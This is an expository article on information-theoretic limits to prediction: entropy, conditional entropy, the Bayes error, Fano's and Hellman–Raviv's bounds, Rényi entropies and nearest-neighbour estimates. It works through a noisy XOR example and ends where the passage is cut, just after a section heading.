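# Entropy, Bayes error and usable information: the limits on prediction

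## Prediction, entropy and the best possible guess

Conditional entropy, the Bayes error and usable information measure how well one quantity predicts another. Conditional entropy is the lowest average penalty any forecaster can reach when the forecasts are probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate anyone can reach by naming a single answer each time. Usable information is a more recent measure for predictors that are restricted in some way, such as to linear formulas. Entropy in this sense comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that the American engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and the Bayes error comes from statistics. Both are now commonly used in machine learning to judge whether a model that performs poorly needs more data or a better design, or whether the answer isn't in the input.

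### A forecaster and a penalty

Suppose a forecaster states, each evening, a probability of rain for the next day. The penalty for each forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, a word that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited to the statistician John Tukey. The penalty is 1 bit if the forecast gave the outcome a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if it gave 1/8, and only 0.152 bits if it gave 0.9. If the forecast gave the outcome a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite. The average penalty over many forecasts is the log loss, which machine-learning papers also call cross-entropy.

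The main reason for using a logarithm is that it turns the product of independent events' probabilities into a sum. Suppose a forecaster gives rain on Monday a probability of 1/2 and snow on Tuesday, independently, a probability of 1/8. The probability of both is then 1/16, and if both happen, the total loss is 4 bits whether the two days are scored separately or together.

Now let the forecaster know the true probabilities p(y). The penalty for an outcome y is then log 1/p(y), the *surprise* of y, and the average surprise is the entropy:

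H(Y) = Σ p(y) log 1/p(y)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and for n possible outcomes it is largest, at log n, when all are equally likely. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) illustrate it with a guessing game in their graduate textbook *Information Theory*. Four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a player has to find the right one by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking about the most likely outcome first, then the next most likely, takes 1.75 questions on average, which matches the entropy of 1.75 bits. The match is exact here because each question splits the remaining probability in half. In general, the best strategy needs between H and H + 1 questions on average.

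With two outcomes, the entropy depends only on the probability p of one of them and is usually written h(p). It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. As p moves away from 0.5, the entropy falls slowly at first. It is still 0.881 bits at p = 0.3, and it is 0.469 bits at p = 0.1.

### The noisy XOR problem

A small artificial example illustrates the remaining definitions. Two fair coin tosses give bits A and B. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The label Y is the XOR of A and B, except that noise flips it one time in ten, independently of the coins. The forecaster sees the input X = (A, B) and must predict Y.

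Before the forecaster looks at X, the labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose the coins then turn out to be A = 1 and B = 0. Their XOR is 1, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The entropy that remains is 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.469 bits, and the other three inputs give the same figure by symmetry. Conditional entropy is the average of this remaining entropy over the inputs:

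H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x) = 0.469 bits

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of X has lowered the entropy:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

Polyanskiy and Wu reach the same expression in communications engineering, where the output of a line that flips each bit with probability δ carries 1 − h(δ) bits of information about a fair input bit.

Shannon showed that knowing X never increases the uncertainty of Y on average, though a particular value of X can increase it. With a noiseless OR in place of XOR, Y is 1 unless both coins show 0, so it is 1 with probability 3/4 and has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Learning that A = 0 raises the entropy to 1 bit, because Y then depends only on the second coin. Learning that A = 1 makes Y certain, so the average entropy after learning A is 0.5 bits, which is lower than 0.811. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty,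 gives the example of a property whose recorded features make a sale look almost impossible. Learning that it is also a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance of a sale up towards one half, which makes the outcome less certain.

### Why no forecaster can beat the entropy

Real forecasters do not know the true probabilities. Suppose the truth is p and the forecaster states q. The expected penalty is Σ p(y) log 1/q(y). Since 1/q is the same as 1/p times p/q, the logarithm splits into two parts:

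Σ p(y) log 1/q(y) = Σ p(y) log 1/p(y) + Σ p(y) log p(y)/q(y)

expected log loss = H(Y) + D(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra average log loss that a forecaster pays for using the wrong distribution. It is never negative. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

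−D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log q(y)/p(y) ≤ log Σ p(y) · q(y)/p(y) ≤ log 1 = 0

with equality only if q matches p at every outcome. The true distribution is thus the single best forecast, and its average cost is the entropy. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when the true distribution is the unique best forecast in this way. Log loss is one of several such rules, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, attaches to each rule its own entropy and its own divergence. For the logarithmic rule these are Shannon's entropy and the KL divergence.

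When there is an input, the same argument applies at each value of x separately. Averaging over x gives

expected log loss = H(Y|X) + average over x of D(p(·|x)‖q(·|x))

Only the second term contains q, so the forecaster can't change the first with any method or amount of computing. H(Y|X) is therefore a lower bound on the expected log loss of every predictor that sees only X. Over a short run, a lucky forecaster can have an average log loss below this bound.

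In the noisy XOR problem the floor is 0.469 bits. Suppose three forecasters all see both coins. The first ignores them and always answers "50 per cent". Its average loss is 1 bit, which is 0.531 bits above the floor. This excess equals the mutual information because the forecaster uses none of the information X provides about the outcome. The second gives probability 0.9 to the XOR of the coins, and its average loss equals the floor. The third is overconfident and gives the XOR probability 0.99. Its average loss is 0.677 bits, an excess of 0.208.

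If 0.99 were the right probability, as the overconfident forecaster believes, the average penalty would be h(0.01), or 0.081 bits. A model's stated uncertainty can therefore be far below the real floor, H(Y|X). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) criticizes the machine-learning literature for repeatedly confusing the two. The entropy of a model's predictions describes the model's beliefs, and it is not guaranteed to match H(Y|X), which describes the process that generates the data.

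Entropy also has a meaning for sending messages, which was Shannon's own concern. He proved that if a source emits symbols with an entropy of H bits each, and a noiseless channel carries C bits per second, then some code can send symbols at a rate arbitrarily close to C/H per second, and no code can exceed that rate. So H is the number of bits per symbol that the best code needs. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likelier messages, about log 1/q for a message of probability q, which is the same as the forecaster's penalty. The KL divergence is then the number of extra bits a sender uses by building the code around the wrong probabilities. If the sender and receiver both already have the coin tosses, a thousand noisy XOR labels take about 469 bits to send.

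### Naming a single answer

Often nobody wants probabilities. A doctor has to choose a diagnosis, or a program has to put a photograph in one folder or another. The natural penalty is then the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that its average is the error rate. Write p(y|x) for the probability of label y once the input is known to be x, its *posterior* probability. Someone who answers c at that input errs with probability 1 − p(c|x), and the best policy is to name whichever label has the largest posterior. The errors that remain under this policy, averaged over inputs, make up the Bayes error:

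Bayes error = Σ p(x) [1 − max p(y|x)]

where the maximum is over labels. In the noisy XOR problem the most probable label is always the XOR of the two coins, its posterior is always 0.9, and the Bayes error is 0.1. It can be tempting to spread one's answers in proportion to the probabilities, naming the XOR nine times in ten and the other label once. That does worse. The error rate becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

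*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida et al., 2022) defines the Bayes error as the lowest expected error that any measurable function can achieve. For practical purposes, this means any rule at all, with no limit on its size or running time. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the Bayes error is positive exactly when the same input can occur with different labels.

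Entropy and the Bayes error both come from the same method, which Bickford Smith and colleagues take from older work in decision theory. The method is to choose a loss, find the action with the smallest expected loss under one's probabilities, and use that expected loss as the measure of uncertainty. Log loss gives entropy, squared error (the usual loss for predicting a number) gives the variance, and zero-one loss gives 1 minus the largest probability. The purpose of a prediction determines which loss to choose, and therefore which measure to use.

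The choice of loss matters because zero-one loss depends only on the label a predictor names, not on the probability it assigns. The overconfident forecaster who gives 0.99 names the same label as the accurate one who gives 0.9, and both are wrong a tenth of the time. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulated task with two classes, where the probability of the more likely class takes one of five values in each case. A summary of the input that kept only the more likely class gave practically the same accuracy as one that also kept its probability, but a substantially larger log loss. Inequalities relate the two limits, entropy and Bayes error, but in general neither determines the other.

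### What "irreducible" depends on

The Bayes error and H(Y|X) are irreducible for a given distribution and choice of input. People often call them irreducible, which can mislead when the distribution or the input can change.

If the forecaster can't see coin B, the label Y is once again a fair coin toss, because B is equally likely to match A or not, whatever A shows. Conditional entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, and the Bayes error rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If the forecaster instead sees both coins and a record of when the noise flipped the label, they can work out Y every time.

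| What the forecaster sees | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One coin | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both coins | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.1 |
| Both coins and the record of flips | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither coin alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they give 0.531 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu use the noiseless version to show that two variables can share no information until a third is known. Someone deciding what to measure by testing candidate inputs one at a time would therefore discard both coins.

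More examples of the same kind do not help the forecaster who sees only one coin. From a million past pairs of A and Y, the forecaster would learn very precisely that Y is a fair coin toss. In the formula for expected log loss, extra data can shrink the KL term by bringing q closer to p, but it does not change H(Y|X). Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge would remove it and *aleatoric* if it is due to chance. As a rule of thumb, *JUCAL* recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features of each sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

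That rule already shows how unstable the word "irreducible" is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard survey, define aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, then ask what "reducible" means. In their example, two classes overlap along a single feature, so no rule can separate them in the region of overlap. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the uncertainty. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, make the point about social science, where they describe claims that some life outcome is unpredictable as "entirely conditional on information sets". They also argue that nobody can know how close a given study has come to the final limit. The table partly supports this, since a forecaster who had both coins but didn't know that a record of flips existed could not tell from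 the data that the last 0.1 could be removed.

Bayes error depends on the distribution as well as the input. A finite dataset with no repeated inputs has a Bayes error of zero when the dataset itself is treated as the distribution, however noisy the process that generated it. A reported Bayes error therefore means little unless the reader knows which distribution it refers to. People can also change the distribution on purpose. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) proposes that data owners alter their data to raise its Bayes error, which would limit what others could learn by training on it.

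More data of the same kind may not even bring a learner down to the floor. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with a hidden fair bit J and an input that is either 0 or 1. At input 0 the labels are coin tosses independent of J, and at input 1 the label is J itself. All the training data come from input 0, but the learner has to predict the label at input 1. Given J, that label is certain, so the floor is zero. The learner still has one full bit of uncertainty after any number of training examples, though a single observation at input 1 would remove it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the kinds of data one can collect. This seems right, and it makes the claim that "more data would help" incomplete without saying where the data would come from.

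A better input must add information about Y that X lacks. By the data processing inequality, if Z is computed from X alone, with no further access to Y, then I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Y), because all of Z's information about Y comes through X.

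## How entropy bounds the error rate

Adding information about Y to the input always lowers the conditional entropy, but it does not always lower the Bayes error. Suppose the noise in the noisy XOR problem comes from replacing the label with a fresh coin toss one time in five. Half of these tosses match the original label, so the label still flips one time in ten, and nothing changes for a forecaster who sees only the two coins. Now suppose the forecaster also sees a marker that lights up whenever a toss has replaced the label. Y is certain to be the XOR of the two coins when the marker is dark, and is a coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit when it is lit. The marker therefore lowers the conditional entropy by 0.269 bits, from 0.469 to 0.2. The Bayes error is still 0.1, because the XOR remains a best guess whether or not the marker is lit, and it is wrong in half of the lit cases.

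Two problems can also have the same conditional entropy but different Bayes errors. If coin tosses replace 46.9 per cent of the labels, and the marker again shows which ones, the conditional entropy is 0.469 bits, as in the noisy XOR problem. The Bayes error is 0.234, more than twice that of the noisy XOR problem.

| Problem | What the forecaster knows about Y | Conditional entropy (bits) | Bayes error |
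|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR | One label has probability 0.9 at every input | 0.469 | 0.1 |
| Marked XOR | A coin toss for a fifth of inputs, certain for the rest | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Coin-flip problem | A coin toss for 46.9% of inputs, certain for the rest | 0.469 | 0.234 |

Entropy and the error rate still limit each other to a range. Fano's inequality gives the lowest error rate that a given entropy allows. A bound usually named after Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv gives an upper limit on the error rate.

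### Fano's inequality

Robert Fano derived his inequality in the early 1950s, while teaching a seminar on information theory at MIT. Suppose there are M possible labels and some rule guesses the label from X. Let E be 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let e be the probability that it is wrong. The derivation asks how uncertain the pair (E, Y) is to someone who knows X. The entropy of a pair is the entropy of one member plus the entropy that the other still has once the first is known, so there are two ways to write the answer:

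H(E,Y|X) = H(Y|X) + H(E|Y,X)

H(E,Y|X) = H(E|X) + H(Y|E,X)

The last term of the first line is zero. X fixes the guess, and Y then shows whether the guess was right. Setting the two lines equal gives

H(Y|X) = H(E|X) + H(Y|E,X)

Both terms on the right have a simple ceiling. H(E|X) can't exceed H(E), which is h(e), since knowing X never raises uncertainty on average. As for H(Y|E,X), nothing is left to learn about Y when the guess was right. When it was wrong, which happens with probability e, Y is one of the M − 1 other labels and has an entropy of at most log(M−1). Therefore

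H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e·log(M−1)

The right-hand side increases as e goes from 0 to 1 − 1/M, the error rate of a blind guess among M equally likely labels, so e must be large when the conditional entropy on the left is large. The derivation doesn't assume a good classifier, so the inequality applies to every classifier, including the best.

In *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, Sason and Verdú (2017) state when the two sides of Fano's inequality are equal for the best classifier. At every input, the best label must have posterior probability 1 − e, where e is the error rate, and the other labels must share the remaining e equally. With two labels, the second condition always holds, so the best label only needs to have the same posterior probability at every input. The noisy XOR problem meets this condition, and its entropy equals the bound, h(0.1) = 0.469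 bits. The marked XOR problem has the same error rate, but the best label's posterior probability varies between inputs, and the entropy of 0.2 bits is well below the bound.

With ten labels and a conditional entropy of 1 bit, the lowest possible error rate e solves h(e) + 3.17e = 1, where 3.17 is log 9. The solution is about 0.135, or 13.5 per cent. A problem has exactly this minimum error rate if, for every input, the most likely label has a posterior of about 0.865 and each of the other nine has about 0.015.

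A simpler version of the inequality replaces h(e) with its largest value, 1 bit, which gives e ≥ (H(Y|X) − 1)/log(M−1). Proofs about how many observations a learner needs often use this version. It is nearly as tight as the full inequality when the entropy is large. With 1,000 labels and 8 bits of conditional entropy, it gives a minimum error rate of 70.3 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent from the full inequality. In the ten-label example, however, it shows only that the error rate is at least zero.

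### The highest error rate a given entropy allows

For two labels the upper bound follows from the shape of the entropy curve. At an input where the less likely label has probability p, the best guess is wrong with probability p and the entropy is h(p). The curve h is concave and passes through 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1/2. It therefore never falls below the straight line between those points, which is 2p. So p is at most h(p)/2 at each input, and averaging over inputs gives

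Bayes error ≤ H(Y|X)/2

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, extended this to any finite number of labels by induction. Let c be the largest posterior and a any other, and merge their labels into one with probability a + c. The merged problem has one fewer label, so by assumption its error, 1 − (a + c), is at most half its entropy. Separating the two labels again adds (a + c)·h(a/(a + c)) to the entropy, and by the two-label result, a is at most half of that amount. Adding the two inequalities shows that the original problem's error, 1 − c, is at most half its entropy.

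The bound is named after Hellman and Raviv, but they acknowledged earlier proofs, including one in a 1966 paper by Chu and Chueh. Alfréd Rényi had already shown a weaker result, that the error is at most the entropy, without the factor of one half.

In *Beyond Fano's Inequality*, Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues (2013) derived both bounds for two labels from a single geometric argument. With the error rate on the horizontal axis and the entropy on the vertical one, an input with posterior p gives a point on the curve h between p = 0 and p = 1/2. A whole problem is an average of such points, so it lies in the region between the curve and the straight line joining the curve's ends. Every point in the region corresponds to some problem, because one can choose the inputs and their frequencies to produce any such average.

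The three problems lie on the edges of this region. Noisy XOR is on the curve, where the error is as low as its entropy allows. Marked XOR and the coin-flip problem are on the straight line, where the error is as high as their entropy allows. An entropy of 0.469 bits allows any error rate from 0.1 to 0.234. For example, if half of a problem's inputs come from noisy XOR and half from the coin-flip problem, it has this entropy and an error rate of 0.167. For two labels, the range is widest at an entropy of 0.722 bits, where the error can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.361.

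With more than two labels, half the entropy is no longer the best upper bound on the error rate once the entropy exceeds 1 bit. Ten equally likely labels with no useful input have an entropy of 3.322 bits, and half of that is 1.66, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. The exact upper bound dates from work in the 1960s by Kovalevsky and by Tebbe and Dwyer. Feder and Merhav derived it again in *Relations between entropy and error probability* (1994), as a counterpart to Fano's inequality. Plotted against entropy, the bound is a chain of straight lines. Its corners correspond to problems in which k labels are equally likely at every input and the rest are impossible, so the error rate is 1 − 1/k and the entropy is log₂ k bits. For k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the error rates are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the entropies are 0, 1, 1.585 and 2 bits.

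Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018) explain the corners with a proof in *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*. They call a posterior distribution flat if all its nonzero probabilities are equal. An input with any other posterior can be split into several inputs with flat posteriors, which always lowers the entropy without changing the best guess or the error rate. The lowest entropy for a given error rate must therefore come from flat posteriors. For example, noisy XOR becomes marked XOR when each posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 is split into a certain label with weight 0.8 and a coin toss with weight 0.2.

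For ten labels, the range of possible Bayes errors is as follows.

| Conditional entropy (bits) | Lowest error (Fano) | Highest error (exact) | Half the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 13.5% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 33.9% | 75% | 1 |
| 3 | 65.2% | 87.5% | 1.5 |
| 3.322 | 90% | 90% | 1.66 |

With ten labels and a conditional entropy of 1 bit, the best possible classifier could be right anywhere from half the time to 86 per cent of the time, which is a wide range in practice. It is right only half the time when the input always narrows the ten labels down to two equally likely ones.

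Knowing more about the errors narrows the range. Hledík and colleagues consider the case where the confusion matrix is known, a table of how often each best guess occurs with each true label. This happens in neuroscience, where researchers decode a stimulus from a recorded response and want to know how much information the response carried. In one of their examples with five labels, four of the guesses are always right, and the fifth is wrong two times in three. The overall error rate is 0.4, which by itself implies a conditional entropy of at least 0.8 bits. Applying the bound to each guess separately raises this minimum to 0.951 bits.

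Letting the classifier decline difficult cases also changes the bound. Hellman and Raviv studied a two-label classifier that answers only when its larger posterior is at least a threshold t. The probability that it answers and is wrong is at most H(Y|X) times (1 − t)/h(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.9, this factor is 0.213, compared with 0.5 when the classifier must always answer. In marked XOR, such a classifier would decline every lit case and never be wrong.

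All these bounds need the true conditional entropy, but in practice people usually have the log loss of a trained model, which is at least as large. The upper bound still holds when log loss is used instead. If a two-label model has a log loss of 0.3 bits, the conditional entropy is at most 0.3 bits and the Bayes error is at most 0.15. Fano's lower bound can fail, because the log loss may be higher than the entropy. In the noisy XOR problem, a forecaster who always answers "50 per cent" has a log loss of 1 bit, and putting that into Fano's inequality would give a minimum error rate of 0.5, five times the true Bayes error. The same error can occur with the best model from a restricted family, since its log loss can be far above H(Y|X).

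### Each loss has its own entropy

The gap between the two bounds arises because they use log loss to bound a different loss, zero-one loss. With two labels, the lowest expected zero-one loss at an input depends on the probability of label 1. It rises in a straight line from 0 at either extreme to 1/2 when the labels are equally likely. The lowest expected log loss follows a concave curve instead. Suppose an input where label 1 has probability 0.9 is replaced by a mixture of inputs where that probability is either 1 or 1/2, with the average kept at 0.9. The average error stays the same because zero-one loss is linear over that range, while the average log loss falls because its curve is concave.

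Between these two lies squared loss. For a forecast of several labels, this loss adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. The true probabilities are again the best forecast, and their expected loss at one input is

Σ p(y|x)·[1 − p(y|x)]

Its average over inputs is the conditional quadratic entropy. For two labels, the quadratic entropy is the parabola 2p(1 − p), which is closer to the tent than the arch is when all three have the same height. Sason and Verdú cite a result by Cover and Hart that the quadratic entropy is at least the Bayes error and, whenever the error is above zero, less than twice it. Nearest-neighbour estimates of the Bayes error also rely on this result. The noisy XOR problem has a conditional quadratic entropy of 0.18. This value alone places the Bayes error between 0.1 and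 0.18, a range less than two thirds as wide as the one from Shannon's entropy.

A common way to select inputs in machine learning is to keep the features that have the most mutual information with the label. This applies the "Infomax" principle, which Ralph Linsker proposed in the late 1980s. Zhao and colleagues justify it for error rates by noting that both bounds rise with the conditional entropy, so minimizing the entropy roughly minimizes the error rate. The justification is loose, because different entropies allow overlapping ranges of error rates. Suppose Y is a fair bit and one sensor reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time. A second sensor reports it without error 70 per cent of the time and is otherwise blank. The second leaves less conditional entropy, 0.3 bits against 0.469, but a forecaster who uses it must guess when it is blank, and so is wrong 15 per cent of the time instead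 of 10.

When mistakes have unequal costs, a feature that leaves less conditional entropy can still lead to a higher expected cost. Zhao and colleagues construct a two-label problem with two candidate features. The first leaves 0.66 bits of conditional entropy and a Bayes error of 0.33. The second leaves less of both, 0.635 bits and 0.216. They then set the cost of a missed positive at 2.5 and that of a false alarm at 0.625. The best classifier using the first feature now has an expected cost of 0.206, and the best one using the second has 0.315. To correct for this, they shift the peak of the entropy curve to the probability at which the two decisions have the same expected cost. The resulting cost-sensitive entropy is 0.410 for the first feature and 0.493 for the second, so minimizing it selects the feature with the lower expected cost. *Limits to extreme event forecasting in chaotic systems*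 (2024) uses cost-sensitive versions of the Fano and Hellman bounds for a similar reason. It calculates the lowest error that any model could achieve in forecasting extreme events.

### From Shannon's entropy to the error rate in steps

Rényi introduced a family of entropies that weight large and small probabilities differently. The order α, a positive number other than 1, sets the weighting:

H_α(Y) = 1/(1 − α) · log Σ p(y)^α

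As α approaches 1, the Rényi entropy H_α(Y) becomes Shannon's entropy. As α grows, the largest probability dominates the sum in its definition, and in the limit H_∞(Y) is log 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely label.

The conditional version needs some care. Simply averaging H_α over inputs can give a number larger than H_α(Y), as if seeing the input had made things worse on average. Suguru Arimoto's definition avoids this by taking the average before the logarithm:

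H_α(Y|X) = α/(1 − α) · log [average over x of (Σ p(y|x)^α)^(1/α)]

At infinite order, the expression inside the average is simply the largest posterior. The average of the largest posterior is 1 minus the Bayes error, so

Bayes error = 1 − 2^(−H_∞(Y|X))

This is an equality, so it gives a single error rate instead of a range. The Arimoto-Rényi family therefore connects Shannon's conditional entropy, at order 1, to the error rate. The three problems show how the measure changes with the order.

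| Problem | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order 2 | Infinite order | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy XOR | 0.469 | 0.286 | 0.152 | 0.1 |
| Marked XOR | 0.200 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.1 |
| Coin-flip problem | 0.469 | 0.426 | 0.386 | 0.234 |

Noisy XOR and the coin-flip problem have the same entropy at order 1, but the difference between their entropies grows as the order rises. Noisy XOR and marked XOR have different entropies at order 1, which become equal as the order rises.

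Sason and Verdú derived versions of Fano's inequality and the piecewise-linear bound for these orders. For noisy XOR, the lower bound on the error is exactly 0.1 at every order, because the condition for equality in Fano's inequality does not depend on the order. The upper bound falls from 0.234 at order 1 to 0.161 at order 2 and 0.108 at order 10. In one of their examples, which has three labels, the true Bayes error is 0.4667. The bounds from Shannon's entropy are 0.4013 and 0.6061. At order 10 they are 0.4640 and 0.4994, and at order 100 the upper bound is 0.0032 above the true value.

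Raising the order does not always improve the bounds, as Sason and Verdú show with a two-label example. Very high orders are also less useful, because an entropy of order 100, for example, depends almost entirely on the largest posterior at each input, and someone who knows those posteriors can calculate the Bayes error directly. Intermediate orders are more useful when one of them is easier to calculate than the error. Ben-Bassat and Raviv (1978), in *Renyi's entropy and the probability of error*, had already used Rényi's entropy to obtain a bound that, for two labels, is never more than 0.09 from the true error, while half of Shannon's entropy can be off by as much as 0.161.

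### Refinements of Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality depends on the number of labels but not on how common each one is. Ho and Verdú, in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*, point out that it need not be tight when the label frequencies are fixed, and they derive the tight bound for that case. Equality in Fano's inequality requires every wrong label to have a posterior of e/(M−1) at every input, where e is the error rate and M is the number of labels. It therefore can't hold if any label's overall frequency is below e/(M−1).

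Suppose that two of ten labels each occur 49.6 per cent of the time, the other eight occur 0.1 per cent each, and the conditional entropy is again 1 bit. Uncertainty about whether a rare label has occurred, and which one, can account for at most 0.091 bits. The remaining 0.909 bits must come from confusion between the two common labels. Fano's inequality for two labels then gives an error rate of at least 33 per cent, compared with a minimum of 13.5 per cent without the label frequencies.

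Ho and Verdú also extended the lower bound on conditional entropy to an infinite number of labels, and studied whether an error rate close to zero implies an entropy close to zero. It need not when there are many labels. If Y is a string of 1,000 bits and a classifier gets the whole string right 99.9 per cent of the time, the conditional entropy can still be 1.011 bits. Only 0.011 bits of this is uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The remaining bit comes from the rare wrong guesses, which can leave the whole string unknown. An entropy close to zero always implies an error rate close to zero, because the error rate is never more than half the entropy in bits.

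The derivation of Fano's inequality has two steps that can lose something, and Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, measure the loss at each. They study language models that fail to report a value stated in their own prompt, and they use Fano's inequality to bound how much information the model's answer carries about the right one. For equally common labels, they show that the true amount exceeds Fano's bound by the sum of two terms:

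h(e) − H(E|answer)

e·[log(M−1) − H(Y|answer, wrong)]

The first term is zero when every answer is equally likely to be wrong, and the second is zero when all the wrong labels are equally likely after a mistake. Suppose a classifier of ten equally common digits is wrong 13.5 per cent of the time for each answer, and confuses each digit with only one partner. Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about the digit to 1 bit, but the true figure is 0.571 bits, and the second term accounts for the whole difference. The same split works with the input X in place of the answer, without any assumption about label frequencies. The 0.269-bit gap between marked XOR and Fano's limit comes entirely from the first term.

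Up to this point every bound has assumed that the data come from a probability distribution. Merhav (2026), in *Fano's Inequality and Channel Capacity in the Individual-Sequence Regime*, proves a version for a single fixed sequence of labels and a single fixed sequence of observations, with no distribution at all. The fraction of labels guessed wrongly, ê, replaces the error probability. To replace the entropy, Merhav cuts both sequences into blocks of m symbols and counts how often each pair of blocks occurs. Treating these frequencies as probabilities gives an empirical conditional entropy per symbol, Ĥ. The result is

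h(ê) + ê·log(M−1) ≥ Ĥ − (log s)/m

Here s is the number of states the guesser's memory can be in between blocks. The guesser may apply any rule within a block, but can carry at most log s bits from one block to the next. Some limit of this kind is necessary because there is only one fixed sequence to guess, and a guesser with unlimited memory could have the answers built in. Merhav also proves a version that replaces Ĥ with the length to which the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a standard file-compression method, can compress the labels when the observations are available. Another version replaces the count of mistakes with a measure of how far each guess is from the right value.

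Bounds of this kind are informative only for very long sequences. With 16 memory states and blocks of 40 symbols, the correction (log s)/m is 0.1 bits per symbol. For Ĥ to reach 0.469 bits per symbol, the empirical entropy must be 18.8 bits per block, which requires at least about 440,000 blocks, or nearly 18 million symbols. On a shorter sequence, Ĥ is small because there are too few blocks, so the inequality allows a low error rate whether or not any guesser could achieve it.

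## Estimating the Bayes error of a real dataset

The Bayes error of the noisy XOR problem is easy to calculate because the problem's definition gives the probability of every label. For photographs or medical records, those probabilities are unknown, and people have only a sample, usually with one label per input, and perhaps a classifier trained on it.

A classifier's expected error rate on new data is an upper bound on the Bayes error, but the bound may be loose. A model that is wrong 12 per cent of the time may be close to the limit, or it may be missing a pattern that a better model would find. The error rate measured on a finite test set is only an estimate of the bound. With 1,000 noisy XOR labels, the best classifier makes between 81 and 119 mistakes in about 95 per cent of samples.

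A lower bound on the Bayes error requires an assumption, because if no input occurs twice in a sample, the sample is equally consistent with noisy labels and with labels that follow exactly from the inputs by some intricate rule. The estimators differ mainly in what they substitute for repeated inputs. Some treat nearby inputs as identical, some fit a model of the whole distribution, and some need several people to label each item.

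### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart analysed it in 1967. As the training set grows, the closest example moves arbitrarily close to the new input, so their labels become independent draws from almost the same posterior. If label 1 has probability η there, the two labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η). The rule's limiting error is therefore

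R = average over x of 2η(1 − η)

which is the conditional quadratic entropy. Let m be the smaller of η and 1 − η, so that the average of m is the Bayes error. Since 1 − m is at least 1/2, 2m(1 − m) is at least m. It is also a concave function of m, so its average is at most its value at the average m. Together these give the Cover–Hart bound:

Bayes error ≤ R ≤ 2 · Bayes error · (1 − Bayes error)

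Cover and Hart needed some conditions on the distribution, which Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, removed. Solving the right-hand inequality for the Bayes error gives a range that depends only on R:

(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ Bayes error ≤ R

For the noisy XOR problem, R is 0.18, which gives the earlier range of 0.10 to 0.18 for the Bayes error. The true value is 0.10. In marked XOR, R is 0.1 and the range is 0.053 to 0.1, with the true value at the upper end. For M labels, Sason and Verdú give the right-hand side of the Cover–Hart bound as e(2 − eM/(M−1)), where e is the Bayes error. With ten labels and an R of 0.18, the Bayes error is between 0.095 and 0.18.

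R is the nearest-neighbor rule's error rate in the limit of infinite data. In a real training set, the nearest example may be some distance away and have a different posterior, and the rule's error rate is then usually higher than R. This rate is still an upper bound on the Bayes error, but using it in the lower-bound formula can give a number above the Bayes error.

Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, avoid the limit by analyzing a finite dataset instead. The user chooses how close two inputs must be to count as the same, and the method measures how much the labels of such inputs disagree. If the average disagreement is K, the lowest possible error on the resulting dataset is between K/2 and K. The result needs no probability distribution, but K depends on the chosen threshold and distance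 measure, and the bounds do not apply directly to new data.

### Densities and divergences

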